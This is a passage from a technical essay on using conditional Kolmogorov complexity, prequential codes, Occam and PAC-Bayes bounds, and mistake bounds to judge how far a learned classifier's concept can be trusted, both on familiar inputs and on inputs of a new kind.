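The other learner has a detector of smiling people from its background but does not know whether the labels follow the detector or contradict it. This learner uses the same formula to predict whether the next label will agree with the detector, counting past agreements instead of yes labels. In this example, the labels always agree with the detector.

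| Label | Probability without background | Bits | Probability with background | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1/2 | 1.000 | 1/2 | 1.000 |
| no | 1/3 | 1.585 | 2/3 | 0.585 |
| no | 1/2 | 1.000 | 3/4 | 0.415 |
| yes | 2/5 | 1.322 | 4/5 | 0.322 |
| yes | 1/2 | 1.000 | 5/6 | 0.263 |
| no | 3/7 | 1.222 | 6/7 | 0.222 |
| yes | 1/2 | 1.000 | 7/8 | 0.193 |
| no | 4/9 | 1.170 | 8/9 | 0.170 |
| Total | | 9.299 | | 3.170 |

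The learner without background needs more than the eight bits it would take to write the labels down directly, because it keeps fitting a trend to the counts when there is none. Using the detector saves about six bits. With 1,000 pictures, half of them smiles, the totals would be about 1,005 bits without the detector and 10 bits with it. Those 10 bits are needed to learn that the labels follow the detector.

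### Why noise counts

Now suppose the labeller made a mistake on the eighth picture. The learner with the detector had given the correct label a probability of 8/9, so the wrong label adds log₂ 9, or 3.170 bits, instead of 0.170. The total nearly doubles, to 6.170 bits, although the classifier the labeller had in mind and the rule "follow the detector" have not changed.

In a large dataset, labelling errors can account for most of the code length. If a random 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, even someone who knows the intended concept needs about 2,860 bits on average to specify which ones, while the concept itself might add only 500 bits to the background. Another 10,000 labels with the same error rate would add about 2,860 more bits without making the concept any more complex.

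Given the background and the inputs, the trained classifier's complexity is still at most the prequential total plus the length of the training program, provided that the program is repeatable. This is because anyone who can reconstruct the labels can train on them and get the same classifier. With noisy labels, this bound may be far too high. The simpler estimate of epiplexity subtracts much of the noise, but it is not a bound.

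A low total also does not show which classifier the learner has found. For instance, a prequential code cannot be used to distinguish the intended concept from the smiley-face recogniser on Yudkowsky's eleven training items.

Retraining a large network after every label would be slow, so one can encode the labels in blocks. A learner might retrain after 1,000 labels, then 2,000, then 4,000, and use the latest version for each new block. The slightly outdated predictions make the code somewhat longer, but it remains valid. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, the ten runs from 1,000 to 512,000 labels together take about as long as one run on a million.

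A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, so one can put the inputs and labels into the prompt in order and read off the probability the model gives each label. The length of the prompt limits how many earlier examples the model can use, much as gzip's window does. Repeating the calculation with the examples in several orders is useful because each order gives a valid bound, and a large spread means that some bounds are well above the best one.

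### The smallest change to a trained model

The other way to avoid counting the weights in full is to describe only how they differ from those of a pretrained model. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* identifies the relevant quantity as the length of the shortest code that turns the pretrained program into the adapted one. Unlike a prequential code, this code describes a classifier, so its length does not grow with the number of labelling mistakes unless the classifier has memorised them.

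A pretrained network may have billions of weights, and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) changes nearly all of them. To find a change with a short description, one can restrict training to a few adjustable numbers. Let w₀ be the list of pretrained weights and z a list of d numbers. A fixed random matrix P spreads these over the whole network:

w = w₀ + Pz.

Training adjusts only z. The matrix may be huge, but a short program can regenerate it from a random seed, so describing the adapted classifier takes d times the number of bits per entry of z, plus a small amount for the seed and the program. The intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest d that reaches a target accuracy, found by repeating the training with different values of d.

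Li, Farkhoor and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They started from random weights, so there was no learned background. A network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits needed 750 adjustable numbers to reach 90% of its usual performance. At 32 bits each, those numbers take 24,000 bits, compared with more than six million for the full set of weights.

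Pretraining brought the number down further. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that with 200 adjustable numbers, RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, reached 90% of its full performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that larger pretrained models tended to need fewer numbers, as one would expect if a larger model is a richer background.

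Those 200 numbers take 6,400 bits at 32 bits each. But the training set has only about 3,700 sentence pairs, so its yes-or-no labels take at most about 3,700 bits. Sending the labels and letting the recipient do the fine-tuning would take fewer bits and give a better classifier. The small number of parameters gives a good bound only if we round each one to far fewer bits. The 90% target is also lenient, because answering "yes" every time is right for about two thirds of the pairs.

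Recent work has reduced the change much further, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab studied low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each of a network's weight matrices. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it matched full fine-tuning even when each thin matrix was a single row or column. For a model with eight billion weights, the method still adjusts a few million numbers. They argue that so few are enough because each attempt provides only about one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded.

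In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted a version of the language model Qwen2.5, with about eight billion weights, by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. They trained it on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, and the adapted model solved 91% of the test problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large for the same performance.

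A change of 208 bits is too small to teach a model arithmetic from scratch. Nearly all of the ability must already have been in the pretrained model, and the change makes the model use it more reliably. A low relative complexity should mean just this, but the measured bound also depends on how the search was done. Supervised fine-tuning would have given a bound hundreds of times higher for the same skill and background, and a better method might reduce the 208 bits further. A large bound may therefore only mean that the training method was poor.

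### When the test is already in the background

Labels can also take few bits to encode because the model was trained on them. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the pretraining data, the model may give each true label a probability of 0.999, and 1,000 labels would then take about 1.4 bits in total. This correctly indicates that K(x|y) is small, since x is easy to obtain from a background y that contains it. But it gives no reason to expect good answers to new questions.

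Jiang and colleagues suspected a milder case of this among their own results. BERT scored 99.2% on DBpedia, a dataset extracted from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining data. BERT would have seen the articles without the category labels, but that may still have made the task easier. gzip scored 99.8% on a set of Filipino posts about dengue fever, but Opitz found that the training and test data appeared to be identical. The nearest neighbour of each test item would then be a copy of it with the right label.

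Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether benchmark problems had leaked into a model's training data by giving it the first 60% of each problem and asking it to continue. A mathematical version of Qwen2.5 reproduced the rest word for word for more than half of the problems in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, but for none of the problems published after its release. Morris and colleagues used a model from the same family, though mainly on a different benchmark, so their 208 bits may partly reflect exposure to similar problems.

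This test detects only verbatim copies, and a model may have seen a translation or a paraphrase. It's safer to measure the code length on examples collected and labelled after the model's training cutoff. If new examples of similar difficulty need many more bits per label than the benchmark does, the benchmark has probably leaked into the training data. If both need about the same number, the benchmark's low code length is more likely to reflect something the model can reuse.

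### The methods side by side

| Method | What it bounds | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress y, then y followed by x, and subtract | The complexity of x given y, roughly, if the compressor works from left to right | Two compressions | y is longer than the window, so most of it has no effect |
| Normalized compression distance | Nothing; it only ranks pairs by similarity | One compression for every pair, which can take hours | A short x looks unrelated to a long y that contains it |
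| Probabilities from a fixed model | The labels given the inputs and the model | One pass through the examples | The model has memorised the labels |
| Prequential coding | The labels given the inputs and the background, and indirectly the trained classifier | Repeated training, or a long prompt | Labelling mistakes make a simple concept look complex |
| Smallest change to a pretrained model | A classifier that reaches the target accuracy, given the model | Many training runs with different numbers of parameters | A poor search gives too many bits, or a lenient target too few |

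## How far to trust the classifier on more data of the same kind

jacobt made trust inversely proportional to relative complexity but gave it no unit. A standard result in learning theory, the Occam bound, supplies one. It takes the number of bits a classifier adds to the background and the number of examples it fits, and gives a ceiling on its error rate, the share of new inputs from the same source that it labels wrongly.

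A classifier that is often wrong will rarely fit thousands of examples by luck. But a learner that searches through enough bad classifiers will eventually find one that does. There are few short programs, so when a short classifier fits, luck is an unlikely explanation.

### Deriving the bound

For a fixed background y, each classifier h gets the weight 2^(−K(h|y)), where K is the prefix version of conditional complexity. The weights of all classifiers add up to at most 1, because different classifiers have different shortest programs and these programs are self-delimiting.

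Now draw m labelled examples independently from one source. If h has error rate ε, it labels all of them correctly with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). Let d be the risk we accept that the guarantee fails, and call h bad if

ε > (K(h|y) ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

A bad classifier fits all m examples with probability less than d × 2^(−K(h|y)). Adding this up over all bad classifiers gives at most d, because the weights add up to at most 1. So with probability at least 1 − d, no bad classifier fits all the examples, and every classifier that does fit them satisfies

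error rate ≤ (K(h|y) ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

The guarantee holds for every classifier at once, so the learner can use any method to choose one after seeing the examples. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents this argument as one of the basic links between learning and compression.

The table gives the ceiling for 10,000 examples and d = 0.01, and the number of examples that would bring it down to 5%.

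| Bits h adds to y | Ceiling with 10,000 examples | Examples for a 5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 800 |
| 500 | 3.5% | 7,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 14,000 |
| 20,000 | none (the formula gives 139%) | 277,000 |

In the invented example about smiles, the intended concept adds 500 bits and so gets an error ceiling of 3.5%. The smiley-face recogniser adds 20,000 bits and gets no guarantee. Yudkowsky's eleven training items are far too few for either, since even a classifier that added no bits would get a ceiling of 42% with so few.

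The learner doesn't have to find the shortest classifier. *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* (Epstein, 2022) describes a 1987 result by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth that allows the classifier's length to grow with the number of examples, m, as long as it grows more slowly than m^α for some α below 1. The number of bits per example then shrinks towards zero.

### How far "inverse proportion" is right

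With a million examples, the ceiling on the error rate is 0.035% for the 500-bit classifier and 1.39% for the 20,000-bit one. The second ceiling is about forty times the first, which matches jacobt's rule. So if trust means the reciprocal of this ceiling, the rule is roughly right for classifiers that fit every example.

It is less accurate when the classifier adds few bits. For d = 0.01, the term ln(1/d) has the same effect as 6.6 extra bits, so a classifier that adds 5 bits has a bound about a fifth as large as one that adds 50 bits, rather than a tenth. This makes the bound less sensitive than jacobt's rule to small changes in the reference machine.

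The proportion also changes if the classifier gets some training examples wrong. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state a common form of the bound for that case:

error rate ≤ training error + √((K(h|y) ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m).

With 10,000 examples and 500 bits, the error rate can now be up to 13 percentage points above the training error. This maximum gap grows with the square root of the number of bits, so forty times as many bits increase it only about sixfold. Sharper versions are close to the first bound when the training error is near zero and move towards the second as the training error grows.

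### Why an upper bound on the bits is enough

The ceiling rises with K(h|y), so it remains valid, though looser, if we replace K(h|y) with the length of any program that produces h from y. We don't need to prove that the program is the shortest, so it doesn't matter here that K is uncomputable.

The code lengths of any self-delimiting code fixed before seeing the examples can replace K(h|y) in the proof, because the code's weights add up to at most 1. The unknown constant between reference machines then doesn't matter, since the bound holds for any language fixed in advance, and a poor choice only makes it looser. One can also try several codes or backgrounds and keep the best, provided that the description records the choice, which takes 10 bits for a thousand options.

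The difference between two compressed sizes will not do, because it can be too low. An estimate of −100 bits, like the one in an earlier example, would give an error rate below zero. The proof breaks down because weights based on such estimates can add up to more than 1. Grünwald and Vitányi warn of a related failure. A learner that measures complexity in a way that matches no prefix code may keep choosing overly complex hypotheses however much data it sees. (A compressor that works strictly from left to right is an exception, because its difference is a valid code length.)

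A prequential total bounds the classifier's complexity given the training inputs, but the background in the Occam bound cannot include those inputs, so the total can't be used in that bound directly. A low total is still good evidence that the classifier will generalize, because the learner predicted each label before seeing it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) derives a separate bound based on prequential regret, the extra bits a learner needs because it has to learn as it goes.

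### What the background may not contain

The proof treats the weights as fixed while the examples are drawn at random. The background must therefore be independent of the labelled sample, and this condition is easy to violate.

Suppose someone labels 10,000 pictures by tossing a coin, and classifier A memorises the labels. If A is included in the background, classifier B, "answer as A does", takes perhaps 20 bits to describe and fits every example. The formula then caps B's error rate at 0.18%, although B will be wrong on half of all new pictures. If A is left out of the background, B takes more than 10,000 bits to describe, and the formula gives no useful guarantee.

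Including the training pictures in y can make the formula's ceiling unreliable, even if the pictures are unlabelled. A classifier could follow the intended concept on pictures in y and give the opposite answer on all others. If the concept adds 500 bits and checking whether a picture is in y adds 50, the formula gives a ceiling of 3.9%. But if y contains all the training pictures, this classifier fits every one of them and is wrong on every picture outside y.

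jacobt's procedure runs into both problems, because the labels are for items in the dataset and each new classifier can build on earlier ones trained on the same items. One remedy is to label pictures from the same source that are not in the background, and to train the earlier classifiers on other pictures again. Another is to count the bits of every earlier classifier that the new one uses. If "smile" builds on "person" and "happy", and each of the three adds 500 bits, the ceiling with 10,000 examples is 10.4% and not 3.5%.

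A background may still contain a great deal of relevant knowledge. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) point out in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* that it must be independent of the particular sample but need not be independent of its source. For a smile classifier, a model pretrained on millions of other photographs of people is a legitimate background, as long as it has not seen the labelled examples.

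The examples must also be independent, so 10,000 frames from one video do not count as 10,000 examples. The bound covers only new inputs from the same source, so it no longer applies if the distribution shifts.

### Networks trained from scratch

Writing out all of a network's weights takes so many bits that the bound is usually vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what one already knows. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of a practical size, obtained by compressing the networks after training. These bounds were still "far from tight". A tight bound would have required compressing the network to about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size achieved.

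Sanae Lotfi and co-authors improved on this in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), they brought Kolmogorov complexity into the bound through weights like those above, and compressed the networks by training only a few adjustable numbers and rounding them. Their *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave bounds for language models with more than 800 million parameters. But the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text, as *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) acknowledges. The later paper counted tokens (words or pieces of words) as data points instead of whole documents, and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

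Qiu and colleagues found a much shorter code in 2026. It describes how to retrain a model without listing its weights or its training data.

1. A teacher model trains on real data.
2. A student model generates numbered candidate texts, using a random seed that the recipient also has.
3. A selection rule picks one candidate in such a way that the result is distributed like the teacher's own text. The code records its number, and the student trains on it.

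Someone with the seed and the recorded numbers can repeat the student's training without the teacher or the data. When the student and teacher nearly agree, an early candidate usually works, so its number takes few bits. The length of the code therefore grows only with what the student still has to learn from the teacher.

For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code came to about 1 bit per parameter, or one bit for every 20 tokens. The previous best bounds, from 2025, came from rounding each weight to 4 bits, or one bit for every five tokens. Qiu and colleagues got a tighter bound than these, even assuming that the rounding did no damage to the model. Their bound also tightened as models grew towards a billion parameters, because the code used fewer bits per parameter.

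These bounds limit the student's loss in predicting the next token, which differs from an error rate on yes-or-no questions. They do not apply to the teacher. Researchers usually compute the length of the code without writing it out, since finding a suitable candidate can take a very long time.

### Networks with a pretrained background

Lamb and colleagues come closer to what jacobt described. They started from five pretrained models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe, and adapted them to four collections of labelled answers. They treat the pretrained model as background, so only the description of the change to it counts towards the bound.

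They used the method Morris and colleagues used to train 13 numbers, and shortened the description further. The smallest version for a model with eight billion weights takes 80 bits, made up of 32 numbers at 2 bits each and one shared 16-bit scale. The table compares these small changes with ordinary low-rank adaptation. Each range covers the five models, and the ceilings hold with 95% probability.

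| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error, ordinary adaptation | Test error, small change | Ceiling, small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

With 300,000 examples, the upper bound on the error is within about two percentage points of the test error. With 792 examples, the bound is better than chance but too high to be of much use for a safety filter. Across the models and datasets, the length of the change predicted the tightness of the bound better than model size did.

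Ordinary adaptation got no guarantee on any dataset. On BeaverTails its changes take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, which is at least 2.7 bits per example. Yet it had the lower test error in every comparison, so choosing by guaranteed error alone would have meant picking the less accurate classifier every time. The table shows ordinary adaptation at its best setting by test error, which slightly overstates its accuracy.

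### Testing on held-out examples

A simpler way to get a guarantee is to finish the classifier first and then test it on examples not used in training. The Occam bound covers this case too, because a classifier finished before anyone draws the test sample can be part of the background, where it adds almost no bits. If it gets all 1,000 test examples right, its ceiling for d = 0.01 is about 0.5%, compared with 3.5% for a 500-bit classifier that fits 10,000 training examples.

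Lamb and colleagues compared the bound from counting bits with the bound from testing on held-out examples, varying the share held out. On the two smallest datasets, testing gave the tighter bound once they held out about 10% of the examples, and on Aegis about 1% was enough. On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other. Counting bits therefore helps most when labelled examples are so scarce that all of them are needed for training. Lamb and colleagues add that a test-based bound depends only on the test error and the sample size, so it gives no information about why one classifier generalises better than another.

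### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems appear to rule out any guarantee of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, the labels a learner has seen are no evidence about the others. For example, a thousand years of blue skies would not make a blue sky tomorrow more likely than a green one. Any learner will therefore be wrong on half of the unseen yes-or-no labels on average.

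This is consistent with the Occam bound, which doesn't guarantee that a short classifier will fit. There are at most 2^500 classifiers of 500 bits or fewer, and each fits 10,000 random labels with probability 2^(−10,000). The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most 2^(−9,500), so a learner given random labels would almost never find a short classifier to trust.

Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights with ones that favour labellings with short descriptions, and show that some learner then does better than chance on average. They call this result "extremely weak". Their main theorem is more informative and concerns a learner that picks the simplest classifier consistent with the labels of m training inputs, drawn at random from a large, finite set. If m is a small share of the set and the inputs are easy to describe, the learner's error rate on the rest is at most about 2K/m,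 where K is the complexity of the true labels given all the inputs. For K = 500 and m = 10,000, this bound is 10%, before adding constants that they estimate at 100 to 500 bits each.

The proof relies on the fact that a random selection cannot be compressed. The learner's classifier matches the true labels on every training input, so any input where they disagree was not in the training set. If there were many such inputs, the training selection could be described in fewer bits than a random selection needs. This is also why it's safe to take all the inputs as given here. A classifier that was right only on the training inputs would have to specify which inputs those were, and that takes many bits.

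A small example shows what happens when the training set is not chosen at random. The inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary numbers, and the true label is the first digit. If the training set consists of the eight numbers that begin with 0, the simplest consistent rule is probably "always answer 0", which is wrong on all of the other eight.

### When the right classifier is complex

A high ceiling is not evidence that a classifier is wrong. Suppose the correct answers depend on an official list with 20,000 bits of arbitrary exceptions. A classifier that contains the list is always right, but 10,000 examples are too few to guarantee its accuracy.

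Noise also makes classifiers longer. Epstein proved that the simplest classifier consistent with every label has an expected complexity of at most K(p) + H, up to a logarithmic term. Here p is the probability distribution that generates the examples, and H is the conditional entropy of the labels, the average number of bits needed to specify them when p and the inputs are known. He also constructed cases that reach this bound, so it can't be improved in general.

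If K(p) is 500 bits and a random 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong, H is about 2,860 bits. A classifier that fits every label may then need about 3,360 bits, which gives a ceiling of 23%. A 500-bit classifier that ignores the noise gets 5% of the training labels wrong, but its ceiling is about 13% under the sharper bound that Lamb and colleagues use, so it is better not to fit the wrong labels.

Grünwald and Vitányi draw a similar conclusion for cases where the truth itself is complex. They argue that preferring simple models is wise while the sample is small, as a strategy for learning and not because the world is likely to be simple. Suppose a 500-bit rule gets 5% of cases wrong and the exact rule takes 20,000 bits. With 10,000 examples, the short rule has an error ceiling of about 13% and the exact rule has none. With a million examples, the short rule's ceiling is still above 5%, while the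 exact rule's is 1.4%.

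## How far to trust it on data of a new kind

The Occam bound limits mistakes only on inputs from the same source as the training examples. If that source never produces a molecular smiley face, a classifier could accept every molecular smiley face and still have an error rate of zero. So even with a million photographs, the bound cannot distinguish the intended smile concept from one that fits the same photographs but also accepts molecular smiley faces.

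### Odds between classifiers that fit

One way to choose between the two is to treat the weights 2^(−K(h|y)) from the proof of the Occam bound as prior probabilities. The proof used them only to share out the risk of failure. As probabilities they express a belief that a classifier with a short description is more likely to be the intended one. Both classifiers get every training label right, so by Bayes' rule the examples leave the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. Let the lead of h over a rival be K(rival|y) − K(h|y). Then

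odds of h against the rival = 2^lead to 1.

A lead of 3 bits gives odds of 8 to 1, and a lead of 20 bits gives about a million to 1. More photographs of people don't change these odds.

This calculation depends on the difference in complexity between a classifier and its rival, not on the classifier's own complexity. Suppose classifier A adds 500 bits to the background and its nearest rival adds 503, while classifier B adds 20,000 bits and its nearest rival adds 20,020. Under jacobt's rule, A gets forty times as much trust as B. But where each classifier disagrees with its rival, the odds favor A over its rival by 8 to 1 and B over its rival by about a million to 1.

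The lead also depends on the input. The smiley-face recogniser and the intended concept both accept a new photograph of a smiling person, so the recogniser doesn't reduce the lead there. Only classifiers that disagree with h on the input reduce it, and their weights add up. If 1,024 classifiers are each 10 bits behind h and all disagree with it on some input, together they weigh as much as h.

The lead of h is limited on data of a new kind. Suppose no training example had some property c. One rival then gives the same answers as h except when c holds, where it gives the opposite answer. Its program can join a program for h to a program that checks for c with a short instruction. So on any input with property c, the lead of h is at most K(c|y) plus a constant.

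For a single odd picture with no short description, this still allows a lead of many thousands of bits. But data from a new source usually share a property that is easy to describe. If all the training photographs show outdoor scenes and the new ones show indoor scenes, describing "indoors" might take only 30 bits given a rich background. The lead on indoor photographs is then at most about 30 bits, however few bits the classifier adds. A richer background can lower this limit, because it gives more such properties short descriptions.

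### How the reference machine limits the odds

Switching to another reference machine can change the lead by up to twice the constant between the two machines. For LISP and Python, with interpreters for both in the background, that constant is about 50 bits, so a lead of 200 bits would probably survive the switch. A lead too small to survive is no evidence, and 20 bits might be too small, even though it nominally gives odds of a million to one.

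A poor choice of language does more harm here than in the Occam bound, which it only loosens. Two languages can both give valid bounds for photographs of people but opposite odds on molecular smiley faces.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make a related objection to explanations of why neural networks generalise. The classical theorems depend on how flexibly a whole class of models can fit data, so the same guarantees would apply to a small class of individually complicated models. Whether a single model is simple depends on how one encodes it, and they know of no theorem connecting its simplicity to good predictions. They argue that calling a model "simple" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

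The odds above rest on an assumption of this kind, that the intended concept is likely to have a short description given the background. jacobt argued for it on the grounds that people constantly use their concepts to explain the sort of material in the dataset. That is a reason to expect a short description, but it doesn't justify treating 20 bits as odds of a million to one.

### A vote with a limited number of mistakes

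If someone corrects the learner while it is in use, there is a guarantee that holds wherever the inputs come from. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) gives the argument for predicting sequences, and it carries over to classifiers. The learner keeps every classifier that has matched all the labels so far. For each new input, it answers yes or no, whichever has more total weight among those classifiers. Someone then reveals the right label, and the learner discards every classifier that got it wrong.

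1. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start.
2. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong answer, and the learner discards it. After M mistakes, at most 2^(−M) remains.
3. The intended concept is never wrong, so its weight, 2^(−K(target|y)), always remains.

The weight of the intended concept cannot exceed the total that remains, so

number of mistakes M ≤ K(target|y).

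In the invented example, the intended concept adds 500 bits to the background, so the vote makes at most 500 mistakes over any number of inputs, even if an opponent chooses them. Without the background, the limit would be 1,200,500. Nobody can run this vote over all programs, because K is uncomputable, but the proof also works for a finite list of programs. With a million equally weighted programs, one of which is right, the vote makes at most 19 mistakes.

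jacobt's procedure follows the simplest classifier that fits instead of taking a vote, and the guarantee for that is much weaker. Each mistake is certain to eliminate only the classifier the learner was following, and nearly 2^500 others may come before a 500-bit concept. In an example adapted from Hutter, there are 1,024 equally weighted rules. Rule 1 says yes to the first picture and no to all later ones, rule 2 says yes to the first two, and so on. The right rule is number 1,000. A learner that follows the first rule on the list that still fits expects the switch at every picture and makes 999 mistakes. The vote makes one, at picture 1,001.

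### What the mistake bound leaves open

The limit depends on the intended concept's complexity, which nobody knows. If the concept includes 20,000 bits of arbitrary exceptions, the vote may need about 20,000 corrections.

The bound also doesn't predict when the mistakes will come, which Hutter notes is impossible to determine in general. The vote could be right on ten million photographs of people and make its first mistake on the first molecular smiley face. The bound counts all mistakes equally, although a mistake that starts a factory could do more harm than one that spoils a photo album.

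If the intended concept has a share s of the weight remaining after training, the vote makes at most log₂(1/s) more mistakes, by the same halving argument. That is at most nine mistakes if the share is one in a thousand, and none if it is above one half. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives more general bounds on future errors from a version of conditional complexity. But calculating s would require knowing which classifier is the intended one.

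Without corrections the guarantee lapses. If nobody objects when the learner accepts the first molecular smiley face, the weights stay as they were and it accepts all the others. A false correction is also harmful, because it makes the learner discard the intended concept for good. (Learners for noisy labels avoid this by giving probabilities, and Hutter gives a bound on their total squared error that is also proportional to complexity.)

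*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* shows that the halving argument breaks down when a learner's actions can affect what it sees next. An error is then certain to eliminate only one program, so the limit is about 2^K mistakes. The paper expresses a strong feeling, backed by weak arguments, that limits proportional to K exist for this case too. The guarantee for passive classifiers isn't enough for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a powerful machine acts on its idea of a smile.

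### Bushnaq's bound for neural networks

The vote is among programs, but practical classifiers are usually neural networks. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a similar bound for networks. SLT is singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning on networks but normally assumes that all inputs come independently from one source. AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of program length.

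Bushnaq's learner starts by treating all weight settings in a large box as equally likely. It predicts each label by averaging the predictions of all the settings, giving more influence to those that predicted the earlier labels well. Let w* be any one setting and ε any small tolerance. A setting counts as close to w* if, for every possible input and label, the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by at most ε. Let C be −log₂ of the share of the box that consists of close settings. For N labels,

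learner's code length ≤ C + Nε + code length under w*.

The proof is short. When one multiplies the learner's probabilities for all N labels together, the result equals the average over the box of the probability that each setting gives to the whole series. Leaving out every setting that isn't close to w* can only lower this average. The close settings make up a share 2^(−C) of the box, and each gives the series at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does. So the average is at least

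2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) × probability under w*,

and taking −log₂ of both sides gives the bound.

Suppose that C is 500 bits, ε is 0.001 and w* encodes 100,000 labels in 50 bits. The learner then needs at most 500 + (0.001 × 100,000) + 50 = 650 bits to encode the same labels. Each time it gives the true label a probability of one half or less, that label takes at least one bit, so this happens at most 650 times. The 100,000 inputs can come from any mixture of sources.

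The learner has no built-in preference for simple functions. A function has a small C if many parameter settings compute it. This is similar to Soares's measure, which adds up the weights of all the programs that compute a function.

The bound assumes that some weight setting predicts well on both the old and the new kind of data. It also assumes that the learner averages over the whole box, whereas ordinary training ends with a single setting. Finally, the learner must update on every label, including those for the new kind of data, so the bound does not cover a network that stops learning after training.

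Closeness on every possible input is also a strict requirement. A setting that agrees with w* on all photographs of people but accepts molecular smiley faces doesn't count as close if w* rejects them. In the usual theory, closeness on average over the training source is enough, so more settings qualify. It is an open question how much larger C is under the strict requirement. Excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can lower C.

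It is also unclear whether networks favour the same concepts as short programs do. Bushnaq conjectures that a learner using programs can predict about as well as any network, apart from the bits needed to describe the network's architecture. The reverse is probably false for some architectures, since the definition of a network used here is broad enough to include families of polynomials. It may hold for networks that can simulate a general computer, but an attempt to prove this for language models that reason step by step ran into difficulties, including how to keep unused weights from interfering with the computation. Until someone proves a result of this kind, a lead in program length may not predict what a network will do.

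### Grue and the red pixel

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until a certain date and blue from then on, and "bleen" if it is blue until that date and green from then on. Before the date, every observation of a green emerald is also an observation of a grue one. Whether green or grue seems more complicated depends on which words a person grew up with. We have to mention a date to define "grue", but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue before the date and bleen afterwards.

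In a language with a word for green, the odds that emeralds will be green depend on the date in question. Suppose each rival hypothesis has emeralds switch from green to blue on a different one of the 36,525 days of the next century. Naming the day takes about 15 bits, and the instruction to switch takes another 5. Only one rival predicts that emeralds will turn blue tomorrow, and those 20 extra bits put the odds against it at over a million to one. But all the rivals predict that emeralds will be blue in a hundred years, and their weights add up, so the odds for green at that date are only 32 to 1.

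In a language with words for grue and bleen, the same calculation favours grue. Adding more records from before the date to the background cannot break this tie, because they contain nothing that distinguishes green from grue.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, try to break the tie by assuming that observations come divided into distinct features, such as colour and time. "Green" depends only on an emerald's colour, while "grue" also depends on time, so a learner that prefers rules with few features chooses "green".

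Their version for image classifiers starts with photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs, or it could learn a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer otherwise. Both rules fit the training data, and a network can represent them about equally easily. But given a new photograph of a cat with a yellow pixel, a network using the second rule would label it a dog.

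Their main theorem concerns inputs with n features. The true rule f depends on at most k of them, and the learner considers only rules that also depend on at most k. The number of training examples needed grows with the sum of k log n, roughly the number of bits it takes to name k of the n features, and a term for how flexible the rules are. With enough examples, every such rule h that fits them has a low error rate on the training source. Its error rate is the same on any new source where the features used by f or h keep the same joint distribution, even if all the other features change arbitrarily.

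Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that h or f uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in both sources, h and f disagree equally often in both.

The features used by the learned rule must stay the same, as well as those used by the true rule. The red-pixel rule also uses the pixel, so the theorem gives it no guarantee once the pixel changes colour. That change doesn't affect a learner that has learned the plain cat-or-dog rule.

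The joint distribution in the new source can differ from the one in training, as long as every event with at least a certain probability in the new source has at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/r, so r = 0.1 requires about ten times as many as r = 1.

But the theorem doesn't cover molecular smiley faces. Suppose the intended concept uses two features, whether the picture shows a person and whether it shows a smile. In training, every smile belonged to a person. The new pictures contain smiles without people, and that combination had probability zero in training. So r is zero, and no number of examples is enough.

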